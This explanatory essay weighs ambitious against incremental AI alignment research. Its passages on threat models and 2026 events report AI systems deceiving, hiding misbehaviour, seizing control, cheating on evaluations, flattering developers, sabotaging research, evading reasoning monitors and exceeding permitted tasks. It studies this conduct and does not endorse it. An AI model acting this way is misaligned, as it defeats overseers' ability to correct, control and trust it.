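# Ambitious Long Shots and Incremental Work in AI Alignment Research: How to Choose Between Them

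## What makes an alignment project ambitious or incremental

AI alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and to keep doing so as they become more capable than their supervisors. Arb Research's yearly review of the field defined the wider area of AI safety in 2025 as technical work to prevent future systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". An ambitious alignment project will probably fail but would change what people can do about alignment if it succeeded, while an incremental project will probably succeed and modestly improve existing methods or knowledge. Either can take years of a career, and alignment researchers disagree about which kind the field needs more of.

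Much of the field works to prevent one kind of accident, in which a company builds a capable AI system that makes and carries out plans, but whose goals differ somewhat from its operators' goals. The system behaves well while its operators can still change it, and eventually seizes control because control helps with nearly any goal. This was the most common account of an AI catastrophe in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with specialists held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven of the specialists accepted it to some degree and two explicitly disagreed.

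Ordinary training does not rule out such an accident. Developers reward a model for outputs they approve of and penalise the bad outputs they notice, so a model that has learned to hide its bad behaviour scores highly, as does one that has learned to behave well. Paul Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the evidence of the last few years has only made it look more likely that models will learn to hide bad behaviour. The post announced his return as head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the mathematical theory of alignment.

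### The main kinds of work

Christiano sorts the large majority of current alignment research by whether it shapes how training generalises, prevents malicious behaviour or detects misalignment.

Generalisation is how a model applies what it learned in training to situations that training didn't cover. Researchers change a detail of training without making the model less useful, then measure how its behaviour changes elsewhere. For instance, they have found that further training on one narrow antisocial task can make a model deceptive and harmful in unrelated settings. One remedy in Arb Research's list is to prompt the model to misbehave mildly during training, so that a small lapse there does not become a general tendency.

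Work on prevention often starts from the more pessimistic assumption that the model is already trying to subvert its supervisors. Researchers design monitors and protocols to get useful work from it while blocking sabotage. Detection includes behavioural tests and monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Training sets the numbers in these long series of arithmetic operations, so nobody designed the individual steps. Researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components that produces one behaviour. They describe what each component computes, then disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Christiano classes the modest forms of this work as generalisation or detection. He distinguishes an ambitious form, which would produce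 explanations strong enough to use in training, so that developers could penalise a bad internal computation without merely teaching the model to disguise it.

Mathematical theory also falls mostly outside his three categories. ARC plans to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves on its training data, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and then build those predictions into the training objective. This plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also assumes that an automated search can find the explanation without much more effort than it took to find the behaviour in training, and he gives that less than even odds. Other theorists study agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised decision-makers, or why deep learning works.

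One commenter on Christiano's post disputed this map, objecting that most of what is called alignment is building training environments loosely associated with good behaviour. Christiano replied that he counts such work among existing methods. The commenter has a point about headcount, since Arb Research puts the company teams that adjust models after their initial training at more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense". Another commenter would have placed ARC's own programme under generalisation. Christiano conceded that the description was fair, but said ARC differs in being willing to make much larger changes to training. A project's subject is therefore a poor guide to its ambition, because cautious and daring projects can share the same subject.

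### A disputed label

In 2026 Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, wrote in a post that he wished the median AI safety researcher were much more ambitious, and he praised people whose risky directions had not worked out. When a commenter found the praise hard to assess, Braun separated two groups he had lumped together. Some people give up high pay and outside credibility for research they believe in, whether that research is ambitious or incremental. Others are ambitious in the sense he meant, because they try to solve fundamental problems where a solution would bring a step change in people's ability to control or guide AI.

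Braun's examples of ambitious work were some mechanistic interpretability, deep learning theory, agent foundations and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. He included only some mechanistic interpretability because he counts it as incremental to apply sparse autoencoders to a new problem or slightly improve them. A sparse autoencoder is a well-known interpretability tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally matches a recognisable concept.

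Others in the thread used the word "ambitious" differently. One commenter was still unclear what people mean by it, did not find some of the interpretability work promoted as "ambitious" all that ambitious, and wondered whether the difference was a matter of taste. A commenter who makes grants proposed a test based largely on method: the work should use mathematics to strive for higher assurance of safety. Deep learning theory meets that test, as would a small theorem that changed nothing, but the work of Byrnes, whom Braun had listed, probably does not. A third commenter associated ambitious proposals with obscurity and guessed that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate them.

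The same disagreement arose in the comments on Leo Gao's *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, wants to understand fully how neural networks work. A commenter replied that this goal is unattainable because no human could hold all the detail that a model contains. If Gao would settle for explanations that are merely more robust than those of rival methods, the commenter added, it was unclear why anyone should call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic. "Pragmatic" here means the approach in Neel Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, in which researchers test their insights on objective tasks chosen as stand-ins for larger goals that nobody can test yet. The commenter still liked most of the projects Gao listed, and thought it plausible that the two of them hardly differed on what to do next. Some of the disagreement about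 ambition is about how to describe work that both sides would support.

### Four properties that come apart

An "ambitious" alignment project can mean one with a large goal, a high chance of failure, a long wait until its first result, or work that outsiders find hard to judge. Separating these meanings clears up much of the confusion. For any two of them, there are actual alignment projects that are high on one and low on the other, though people often speak as if a project that is high on one must be high on all.

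A project with a modest goal can still be unlikely to succeed. ARC maintains AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One has 432 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while a frontier model may have trillions. Christiano says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks, and he doubts that any other interpretability approach can. A commenter replied that he had done it, but he offered a summary written by an AI model and keeps the code private, so the claim remains unchecked. Explaining AlgZoo would not protect anyone by itself, but the method might later be useful for larger networks.

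The size of a project's goal is also a poor guide to how long a researcher must wait for results. Gao's goal is about as large as any in the field, and he concedes that it may be impossible, but partial results have come within a few years. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each made up of 64 channels. Gao reports that his team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favours the newer method, because his team trained new models that are easier to interpret instead of explaining an existing one.

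Some modest projects are hard to judge. Suppose a developer adds a training exercise that penalises one form of cheating on programming tasks, and the measured rate of cheating falls. An outsider cannot tell from the lower rate whether the model has stopped cheating or become better at avoiding the penalty, and the developer may not know either.

Christiano gives ARC's programme as a whole roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He also sees a significant chance that, if ARC is going to fail, it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because the bet is specific and falsifiable. A researcher who joins such a project therefore risks less time than the low odds suggest.

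A project that is unlikely to succeed can also have a clear test of success. Christiano expects a chess-playing network to be about as hard to explain as a language model, but he can say what an explanation should do. It should predict how often the network beats a particular opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing out the games would take. Someone who didn't know the underlying mathematics could check whether a proposed explanation meets this standard.

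A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can flag suspicious passages almost as soon as a developer switches it on. When it flags nothing, the result is much harder to interpret because, as Arb Research notes, the approach relies on the written reasoning staying faithful to the reasoning that produces the answer.

Only two of the four properties are needed to distinguish ambitious projects from incremental ones. An ambitious bet, or long shot, is unlikely to succeed, but its success would change what people can do about alignment. Incremental work is likely to give a usable result that modestly improves existing methods or knowledge. Existing methods here are the training, monitoring and testing techniques now used on large models, and their direct extensions. By these definitions, ARC's programme is an ambitious bet, and the AlgZoo problem is a step within it. Braun's new application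 of a sparse autoencoder is incremental. The definitions leave out waiting time and obscurity, though both strongly affect whether a researcher can find a job or a grant.

### Expected value and variance in a two-project example

Researchers can compare a small chance of a large success with a large chance of a small one by calculating each project's expected value and variance. The expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, which is the average result of repeating the same gamble many times. Variance measures how widely the outcomes scatter around that average. It is the probability-weighted average of their squared distances from the expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, has the same units as the outcomes.

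In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two projects require the same time and money. The long shot has a 5% chance of a result worth 100 units, and the incremental project has an 80% chance of a result worth 3 units. The units measure whatever the researcher cares about, such as a reduction in the risk of a catastrophe, and either project is worth nothing if it fails.

| | Long shot | Incremental project |
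|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 80% |
| Value of a success | 100 | 3 |
| Expected value | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.80 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Variance | 0.05 × 95² + 0.95 × 5² = 475 | 0.80 × 0.6² + 0.20 × 2.4² = 1.44 |
| Standard deviation | about 21.8 | 1.2 |

The long shot has about twice the expected value of the incremental project, but its standard deviation is more than four times its expected value, while the incremental project's is only half its expected value. If two researchers each take one of the projects and the outcomes are independent, the one with the incremental project does better 76% of the time, the one with the long shot does better 5% of the time, and both get nothing the remaining 19%. A risk-neutral person, in economists' terms, ranks options by expected value alone and so picks the long shot. A risk-averse person accepts a lower expected value in return for a smaller spread,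 and may reasonably pick the incremental project.

The ranking depends on the two figures that are hardest to know, the long shot's chance of success and the value of a success. If a success is worth 100, the long shot matches the incremental project's expected value of 2.4 when its chance of success is 2.4%. If the chance is 5%, the two projects break even when a success is worth 48. With a success worth 100, a researcher who takes the long shot believing its chance is 5%, when it is really 2%, has chosen the worse project even by the risk-neutral standard. One career allows far too few attempts to tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance.

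## Asking whether incremental results can add up to a solution

In the two-project example, the incremental result is worth 3 units no matter what the rest of the field achieves. That assumption is generous, because a modest improvement may protect nobody if a harder problem stays unsolved. Researchers who disagree about ambitious work often disagree about how results combine, and two simple models of how they combine lead to opposite recommendations.

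### Two models of how results combine

In the additive model, each result removes part of the risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and each of ten possible results would lower it by one percentage point. If researchers achieve all ten, the chance falls to 10%, and if they achieve only five, it falls to 15%. No result depends on any other, so researchers should pursue whichever one they can achieve with the least effort.

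In the all-conditions model, safety requires several conditions to hold together. Suppose developers must be able to notice an AI system's bad behaviour, correct it with further training, and make the correction last in later systems far more capable than their supervisors. If the conditions are independent, the chance of safety is the product of their chances. In the invented figures below, noticing and correcting are fairly easy, and making the correction last is hard.

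| | Notice | Correct | Make it last | Chance of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 80% | 5% | 3.2% |
| Progress on the easy conditions | 95% | 95% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Progress on the hard condition | 80% | 80% | 20% | 12.8% |
| Hard condition met | 80% | 80% | 100% | 64% |
| Hard condition met, with progress on the easy ones | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90.3% |

While the hard condition stands at 5%, progress on both easy conditions adds only 1.3 percentage points to the chance of safety. Once someone has met the hard condition, the same progress adds 26 points, twenty times as much. Easy work is therefore not wasted in this model, provided it still applies once the hard problem is solved, but its value depends on someone else solving that problem. At the starting point, one point of progress on the hard condition raises the chance of safety by 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 points. One point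 on an easy condition raises it by 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 points, a sixteenth as much.

In the two-project example, these figures cut the incremental result's expected value from 2.4 to 0.12 if it has value only when the hard condition holds. A long shot aimed at the hard condition also needs the easy conditions, but they hold together 64% of the time, so its expected value drops only from 5 to 3.2.

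Observations could show which model is closer to the truth. If the additive model is roughly right, a fix that works on one AI system should keep most of its effect on a more capable one, different safeguards should miss different cases, and serious failures should become rarer as fixes accumulate. If the all-conditions model is right, measured failures may decline for years before several safeguards stop working at about the same level of capability. Until systems reach that level, a record of declining failures fits both models. Researchers would learn most by applying a weaker system's fix to a stronger one without readjusting it, or by counting how often several safeguards miss the same case.

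### The case that easy results do not add up

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compared most of the field to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see. In his view, most researchers pick easy problems, whether or not those problems are plausible bottlenecks to human survival. One of his examples is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when its operators cannot check. A newcomer notices that a capable system could tamper with its operators' sensors, which would hide any trouble from them and leave them without reliable feedback for training the system or testing a fix. She briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and returns to an easier version of the problem. If that version assumes that the sensors work, then in the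 all-conditions model a result on it makes no progress on the hard condition.

Wentworth mostly assumes that the field works this way and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. His essay is about the causes, one of which is that the field selects researchers who do easy work. He grants that even if this explanation is correct, the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on.

The arguments he refers to include a 2022 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*. Soares expected an AI system's abilities to extend, at some point, far beyond anything it was trained on, while whatever had kept its behaviour in line would not extend with them. He asked whether each plan, if it succeeded on its own terms, would help with that problem. One proposal was to train systems to be truthful, so that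 operators could ask them whether they were plotting. Soares replied that this plan assumes a solution to the hard part, because nobody knows how to keep a system truthful through such a jump in ability, and anyone who did could also keep it directed at other goals.

Soares was less critical of interpretability, but thought it would solve the problem only if three things were all true. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the jump, the system's design would have to make it unusually easy to aim at a chosen goal, and the tools would have to give researchers enough understanding to aim it. He was sceptical of all three. Even if each had an invented 30% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all three would be only 2.7%. He still wanted more interpretability research, because he expected it to multiply the value of some other plan that nobody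 yet had. Similarly, meeting the easy conditions in the table becomes valuable when someone meets the hard one.

Soares also doubted that the existing agendas would combine into a solution. When he imagined a larger field succeeding, it was mostly because one of many separate attempts worked. He did not expect any particular agenda to succeed, but he wrote that a hundred fairly uncorrelated ones, pursued by two hundred people, might put the odds in humanity's favour. If each agenda had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 87% with a hundred agendas and less than 10% with five. He thought the problem was of normal difficulty but had very few people working on it, and by his count only a handful were making such attempts.

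Soares's case depends heavily on the sudden jump in ability, which he asserted in the post without fully arguing for it. The opponents in his dialogues are also imaginary versions of real researchers, most of whom he had not consulted. His view is also hard to test in time. Some colleagues said they would change their minds if alignment proved harder than expected, but Soares objected that his model predicted little advance evidence beyond what people already had.

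### Tractability, indirect progress and layered safeguards

One reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of effort produces. This can be true even in the all-conditions model. With the figures in the table, a point of progress on the hard condition is worth 16 times as much as a point on an easy one, so if it takes more than 16 times as much effort, researchers should work on the easy conditions. Wentworth answers that some people do make progress on the hard problem. He mentions physicists in particular, and puts the necessary skill at roughly the level of a physics postdoc. If he is right, tractability depends on who is doing the work, and the reviewer may be right about most researchers but wrong about a few.

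A second reviewer found much of the essay insightful but objected to treating alignment as a field that exists to solve one given problem. The reviewer thought researchers with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great work by trying to understand AI systems scientifically. Gao made a similar point from the history of language models. Neural networks turned out to be a large step towards general ability, although critics had long held that they picked up surface patterns and made no progress on real understanding, and many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Gao added that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference are useless for building general AI, yet the field still moves alarmingly fast.

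Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but complained that in alignment even the most successful ideas are poor. He proposed that, to count as progress, work should be general enough to remain relevant once the rest of the problem is solved. By that criterion he was fairly positive about interpretability, and thought it might plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. He dismissed other programmes that Gao defended, including research on why neural networks generalise as they do, though he made an exception for one school of theorists in that area.

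Gao's history shows that outsiders can misjudge which work leads toward a hard goal. It is a weaker guide to alignment, because people who build more capable models can usually see whether they have succeeded. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, notes that capabilities research benefits from many clear numerical measures. Alignment has fewer of them, so researchers could take longer to notice that they are pursuing the wrong approach.

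Another reply is that no single method has to be good enough alone. Suppose a training fix, a monitor and a pre-release test each miss 20% of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of those cases will get past all three. Developers can also repair each safeguard after it fails, if the failure is survivable. In Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, argued that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argued that developers can fail many times and learn, because progress has been smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right about that, Soares's jump in ability will not happen, or will not matter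 much.

Smooth progress so far is evidence against a sudden jump, but a system can also cross a threshold gradually. Leike told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", since today's models are not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, expected many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. The calculation for layered safeguards also holds only if their misses are independent. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, several safeguards can miss the same cases, and in the worst case the three together miss 20%, the same as one alone.

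### Handing the research to AI systems

Humans may also not need to solve the hard part themselves. Carlsmith proposes aiming first for AI systems that safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He reasons that building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would itself qualify. It is probably much easier, and its builders would then have fast and plentiful help with the rest of the problem. In the all-conditions model, incremental methods would have to work only up to the level of a human expert, and the automated researchers could then work on the hard condition.

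Carlsmith thinks this has a real chance of working, and he spends most of the essay on how it could fail. The systems might be scheming, which means pursuing power while hiding their aims. They could then sabotage the research or withhold their best work. Even if the systems aren't scheming, developers may be unable to judge their research. The systems could cheat on evaluations or flatter the developers' existing views, and some of the work might be too difficult for the developers to assess.

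Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs, given how well humans have evaluated ordinary science. He worries more about conceptual research, such as work on the nature of agency or on the overall case that a system is safe, where evaluators can do little except think and argue, and where experts still disagree. He proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve the evaluation of everything else. That would not work if building the first trustworthy automated researcher required major conceptual advances that humans could not make alone, because the help would have to come from the system they were trying to build. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that no such advances are necessary, but he does not rule out that they are.

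Carlsmith's remaining worries are practical. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train AI systems on, and developers may not invest enough staff, money or computing power. They may also run out of time, since automating research would also speed up the development of more capable systems. Carlsmith has no clever remedy for these problems, and he considers it extremely important that developers be able to hold capabilities back.

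Christiano is less confident that AI help will arrive in a usable form. If existing methods break down, he expects people to gain months or years to find new ones, but to spend much of their attention on immediate threats. AI systems may still produce conceptual work that looks good at first but isn't, and people may struggle to understand machine-made solutions quickly enough to trust them. He concludes that AI assistance will help a lot but that preparation will still matter.

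### Christiano's estimate and correlated failure

Christiano's position lies between the two camps. In 2026 he guessed a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. His estimate of the chance that AI takes over is similar but separate, because developers could apply adequate methods badly, and researchers could find a new approach after the old ones fail.

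His estimate is this high because he expects the methods to fail together. Attempts to shape how training generalises could all fail if sufficiently capable models come to pursue whatever earns reward in training, however developers arrange the details. Attempts to prevent malicious behaviour share a different limit, because at some unknown level of capability humans will be unable to recognise a malicious act even when an adviser they cannot trust points it out. Detecting the problem would still be useful, but the developer would then have to slow down or respond with the same methods that had stopped working.

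The chance that every method fails depends heavily on whether their failures are correlated. Suppose there are three families of methods, each with a 25% chance of breaking down. If they fail independently, all three fail only 1.6% of the time, but if they always fail together, all three fail 25% of the time. Independent failures would produce that same 25% only if each family had a 63% chance of breaking down. Adding another method of the same sort does little against a shared cause of failure, so an approach that rests on different assumptions helps more, even if it is less likely to work.

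His figures also limit the case for ambitious work. They leave a 70–80% chance that existing methods do not fundamentally break down, and in that case the main task is to improve them and apply them well, which is largely incremental work. The range is a guess, as he says.

### What happened in 2026

The most direct evidence for the additive model comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial used about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents kept revising their methods for up to 48 hours. They could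 see their scores on several benchmarks, but not on one that the researchers held back.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, a small version of the test that would distinguish between the two models. Anthropic reported that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The 28 human researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

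Chen and colleagues also found signs that the gains do not simply add up. Fixing one failure can worsen another, so when they had agents address all ten together in a larger Anthropic model, they rejected any method that made any of the ten significantly worse. In the main experiments, the models' instruction-following scores fell by about 10 to 12 points for five of the ten failures. Those drops were within the margin of error, but the capability check was too coarse to rule out a real loss of that size.

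The study is also relevant to Carlsmith's proposal, since Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it brought that version's alignment score in simulated adversarial conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So a weaker system can do useful alignment work on a somewhat stronger one when a good measure of success exists. But Chen and colleagues chose failures people already knew how to measure, and they note that without a benchmark for a failure, the agents would have nothing to optimise. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also confirmed cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts. None of the reported methods came from cheating, though the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

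The researchers looked for that cheating with a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning. In September, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in how well such monitors can follow the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The additive model leaves out the possibility that a safeguard loses value from one AI model to the next. Developers also use these monitors to check the results of other safety work, so one loss can weaken several safeguards together, as Christiano's argument would suggest.

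However, the evidence is far from showing a breakdown. OpenAI said that its findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it had seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its computation without writing anything down. Several experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried more about later models, fearing that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Astra's test results can't settle whether that will happen, because it depends on what those companies do.

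Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that it was also better at finishing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficult balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within limits. The episode supports the case for layered safeguards, since pre-release tests caught a problem that training had left in place and OpenAI acted on the result. It also shows that alignment can get worse as capability improves, even from one version to the next. It is weak evidence about whether the tests would catch a more capable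 model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

In a September assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that it had no warning from its pre-release audits of misalignment this severe. It also reported that one contributing fault, biased reasoning, had become less common across its released models over time, which it tentatively attributed to better training. The audits therefore missed a serious problem even as one measured failure became less common. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. These should make the same behaviour easier to catch, but they depend on developers knowing what to look for.

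## Estimating what a success would be worth

In the two-project example, a successful long shot is worth 100 units and a successful incremental project is worth 3. Anyone choosing between real projects has to estimate this ratio. A common reason to expect a large ratio is that research impact seems to be heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme results make up much of the total.

### How multiplication produces extreme results

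The value of an alignment result may depend on how important the problem is, how much of it the result solves, whether the method works on the largest models, how many developers adopt it, and whether it arrives in time. These factors multiply, because even a perfect method protects nobody if no developer uses it.

Suppose each of the five factors is equally likely to be 1 or 3, independently of the others. This gives 32 equally likely combinations, and the table shows one invented project for each.

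| Factors equal to 3 | Number of projects | Value of each if factors multiply | Value of each if factors add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 27 | 11 |
| 4 | 5 | 81 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 243 | 15 |

If the factors multiply, the best project accounts for 24% of the total value and the best six account for 63%. If the same factors add, those shares are only 5% and 25%. Multiplication also makes the average much higher than the typical value. Half of the projects are worth 9 or less, but the average is 32.

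With more factors, the values approach a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. This happens because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution. Most values in a lognormal distribution are below the average, with a long tail above. The approximation is poor if one factor dominates or if the factors depend strongly on one another.

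A lognormal distribution also has no zeros, so a researcher has to account for outright failure separately, as the two-project example does. *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) similarly distinguishes a project's value if it succeeds from its prospects of succeeding.

The gap between the typical and the average success can change the choice of project. At a 5% chance of success, the long shot's successes must be worth 48 on average to match the incremental project. Suppose a researcher expects a typical success to be worth only 40, and the values are lognormal with that median. If the standard deviation of the value's natural logarithm is 1, the average success is worth about 66 and the long shot is the better bet. If it is 0.5, the average is about 45 and the incremental project is better. Few people could say which spread is right for a kind of success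 that nobody has seen yet.

### What citation records show

Nobody has measured how much individual papers have reduced the risk from AI, so the evidence comes from citations in other sciences. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals over at least 20 years. Only 5% of them had ever written a paper that reached 200 citations within ten years of publication, and 20% had never written one that got more than 20 in that time.

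The citation counts were close to lognormal. A lognormal distribution with the reported parameters has a median of about 7 citations and an average of about 12, and its top 10% of papers receive about 40% of all citations.

Sinatra and colleagues also found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Most physicists published it within 20 years of starting out, but the same timing appeared when the researchers shuffled the citation counts within each career, so the timing reflected how many papers physicists wrote at each stage. Experience did not make a physicist's next paper any more likely to be their best. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same pattern in creative careers more widely.

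Success still depends partly on the scientist. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, a paper's impact is Q × p, where Q is a stable number for each scientist and p is a luck factor drawn from the same distribution for everyone. On a logarithmic scale, p has a variance of 0.93 and Q has a variance of 0.21, and the two are uncorrelated, so p accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in impact between papers.

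"Luck" is a loose name for p, which covers everything that varies from one paper to the next, including the project's potential. A physicist who regularly chose better projects would have a higher Q, so a high Q could reflect good judgement about projects, skill in carrying them out, or both.

About 20 papers are enough to estimate Q to within 10%. According to the model, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers for the most cited one to get 30 citations on average, while a physicist with a Q of 10 who writes as many can expect 250 for theirs. Predicting who will write a highly cited paper is therefore easier than predicting which paper it will be. This is of limited help to new alignment researchers, who have rarely written 20 papers.

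The sample leaves out people who quit science early, and other models may explain the same records. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) allows a person's Q to rise for a limited period. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) questions whether the model needs talent at all. It upgrades an older model, in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of their references, and argues that the result could also explain the pattern that Sinatra and colleagues attribute to Q.

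Wang, Song and Barabási (2013) found in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* that papers with exceptional long-term impact appear to be the hardest to recognise from their early citations.

### What happens to novel papers

A study of novelty bears more directly on the choice between ambitious and incremental work. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined the journals cited by 661,643 papers published in 2001 across all fields. A paper counted as novel if it cited two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. It scored higher if those two journals had seldom been cited alongside the same other journals.

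Most of the papers (89%) made no new pairing. The researchers called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field. They followed citations for 15 years and adjusted for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration.

| Outcome after 15 years | Highly novel papers compared with papers that made no new pairing |
|---|---|
| Spread of citations | 18% greater dispersion |
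| Being in the top 1% of the field | 57% higher odds |
| Being in the top 10% rather than the middle 80% | 18% higher odds |
| Being in the lowest 10% rather than the middle 80% | 15% higher odds |

Novel papers therefore had more extreme outcomes in both directions, as one would expect of riskier work. Highly novel papers were also less likely than others to be top-cited in their first couple of years, and had a significant advantage only from the fourth year. The advantage came from other fields, where their odds of being highly cited were 95% higher. Within their own fields, they had no significant advantage even after 15 years.

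Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman's paper on getting synthetic mRNA into cells without provoking the immune system was recognized slowly. Several leading journals rejected it before it appeared in 2005, and it did not reach 500 citations until 2015, according to *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021). The work later became part of the basis for the Covid-19 vaccines. An alignment result could lose most of its value if recognition took that long and capable AI systems arrived first.

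Novelty gives a paper a modest advantage. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, a highly novel paper, with odds 57% higher, has a chance of about 1.6%. The method may miss some failures, because Wang and colleagues counted a new pairing only if another paper reused it within three years, but their main results held when they tried other choices.

Studies of published papers have a more general problem, since many failed projects never produce a paper. Franzoni and colleagues discuss biochemistry research in which papers on previously unexplored chemical relationships received 52% more citations on average than papers on known ones. If exploratory projects yield a paper less than about two-thirds as often as projects on known relationships, they lose this advantage in citations per project, because 1 ÷ 1.52 is 0.66. Franzoni and colleagues suspect that the premium is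 too small to make up for the extra risk of failure. *The Right Job and the Job Right* (2019), which measured novelty by unusual pairs of keywords in more than ten million papers, reports a premium of over 40% and has the same problem.

### From heavy tails to long shots

The argument for long shots starts from the claim that a small share of research produces most of the value. Researchers should therefore aim for work in that small share, and ambitious projects seem the most likely to belong to it. In AI safety, people often apply the argument to researchers as well as projects, because a researcher's ability, judgement, time and computing power also multiply each other's effects.

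Even if the value of projects turns out to be heavy-tailed, researchers may not have been able to predict which ones would be in the tail. A lottery's prizes have an extremely heavy tail, but no ticket is a better buy than any other. In the 32-project example, a researcher who knows nothing about the five factors expects a value of 32 from every project. One who can tell which problems are important, and picks a project where that factor is 3, expects 3 × 2⁴ = 48. This knowledge helps more because the factors are multiplied. If they were added, it would raise the expected value only from 10 to 11.

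Multiplying the factors also gives some long shots a low estimated value. A project on the most important problem in the field is worth little if its chance of progress is close to zero. Problems that are hard enough to matter but give researchers somewhere to start may score higher. One example is designing the first usable measure of a danger that developers cannot yet test for, which would let many other people work on reducing it.

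Incremental work can also be exceptionally successful. Most of the top 1% of papers in Wang and colleagues' data must have had no new pairing of journals in their references, because few papers had one. Their share is about 87% by a rough calculation that ignores the study's adjustments. A paper without a new pairing isn't necessarily incremental, but Wang and colleagues also note that many breakthroughs come from a series of incremental studies that follow a novel idea.

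Staying with an existing line of research can be a long shot. Franzoni and Stephan give the example of James Allison, who spent most of his career on antibodies that release the immune response to cancer. He persisted when clinicians were sceptical and drug companies had lost interest, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2018.

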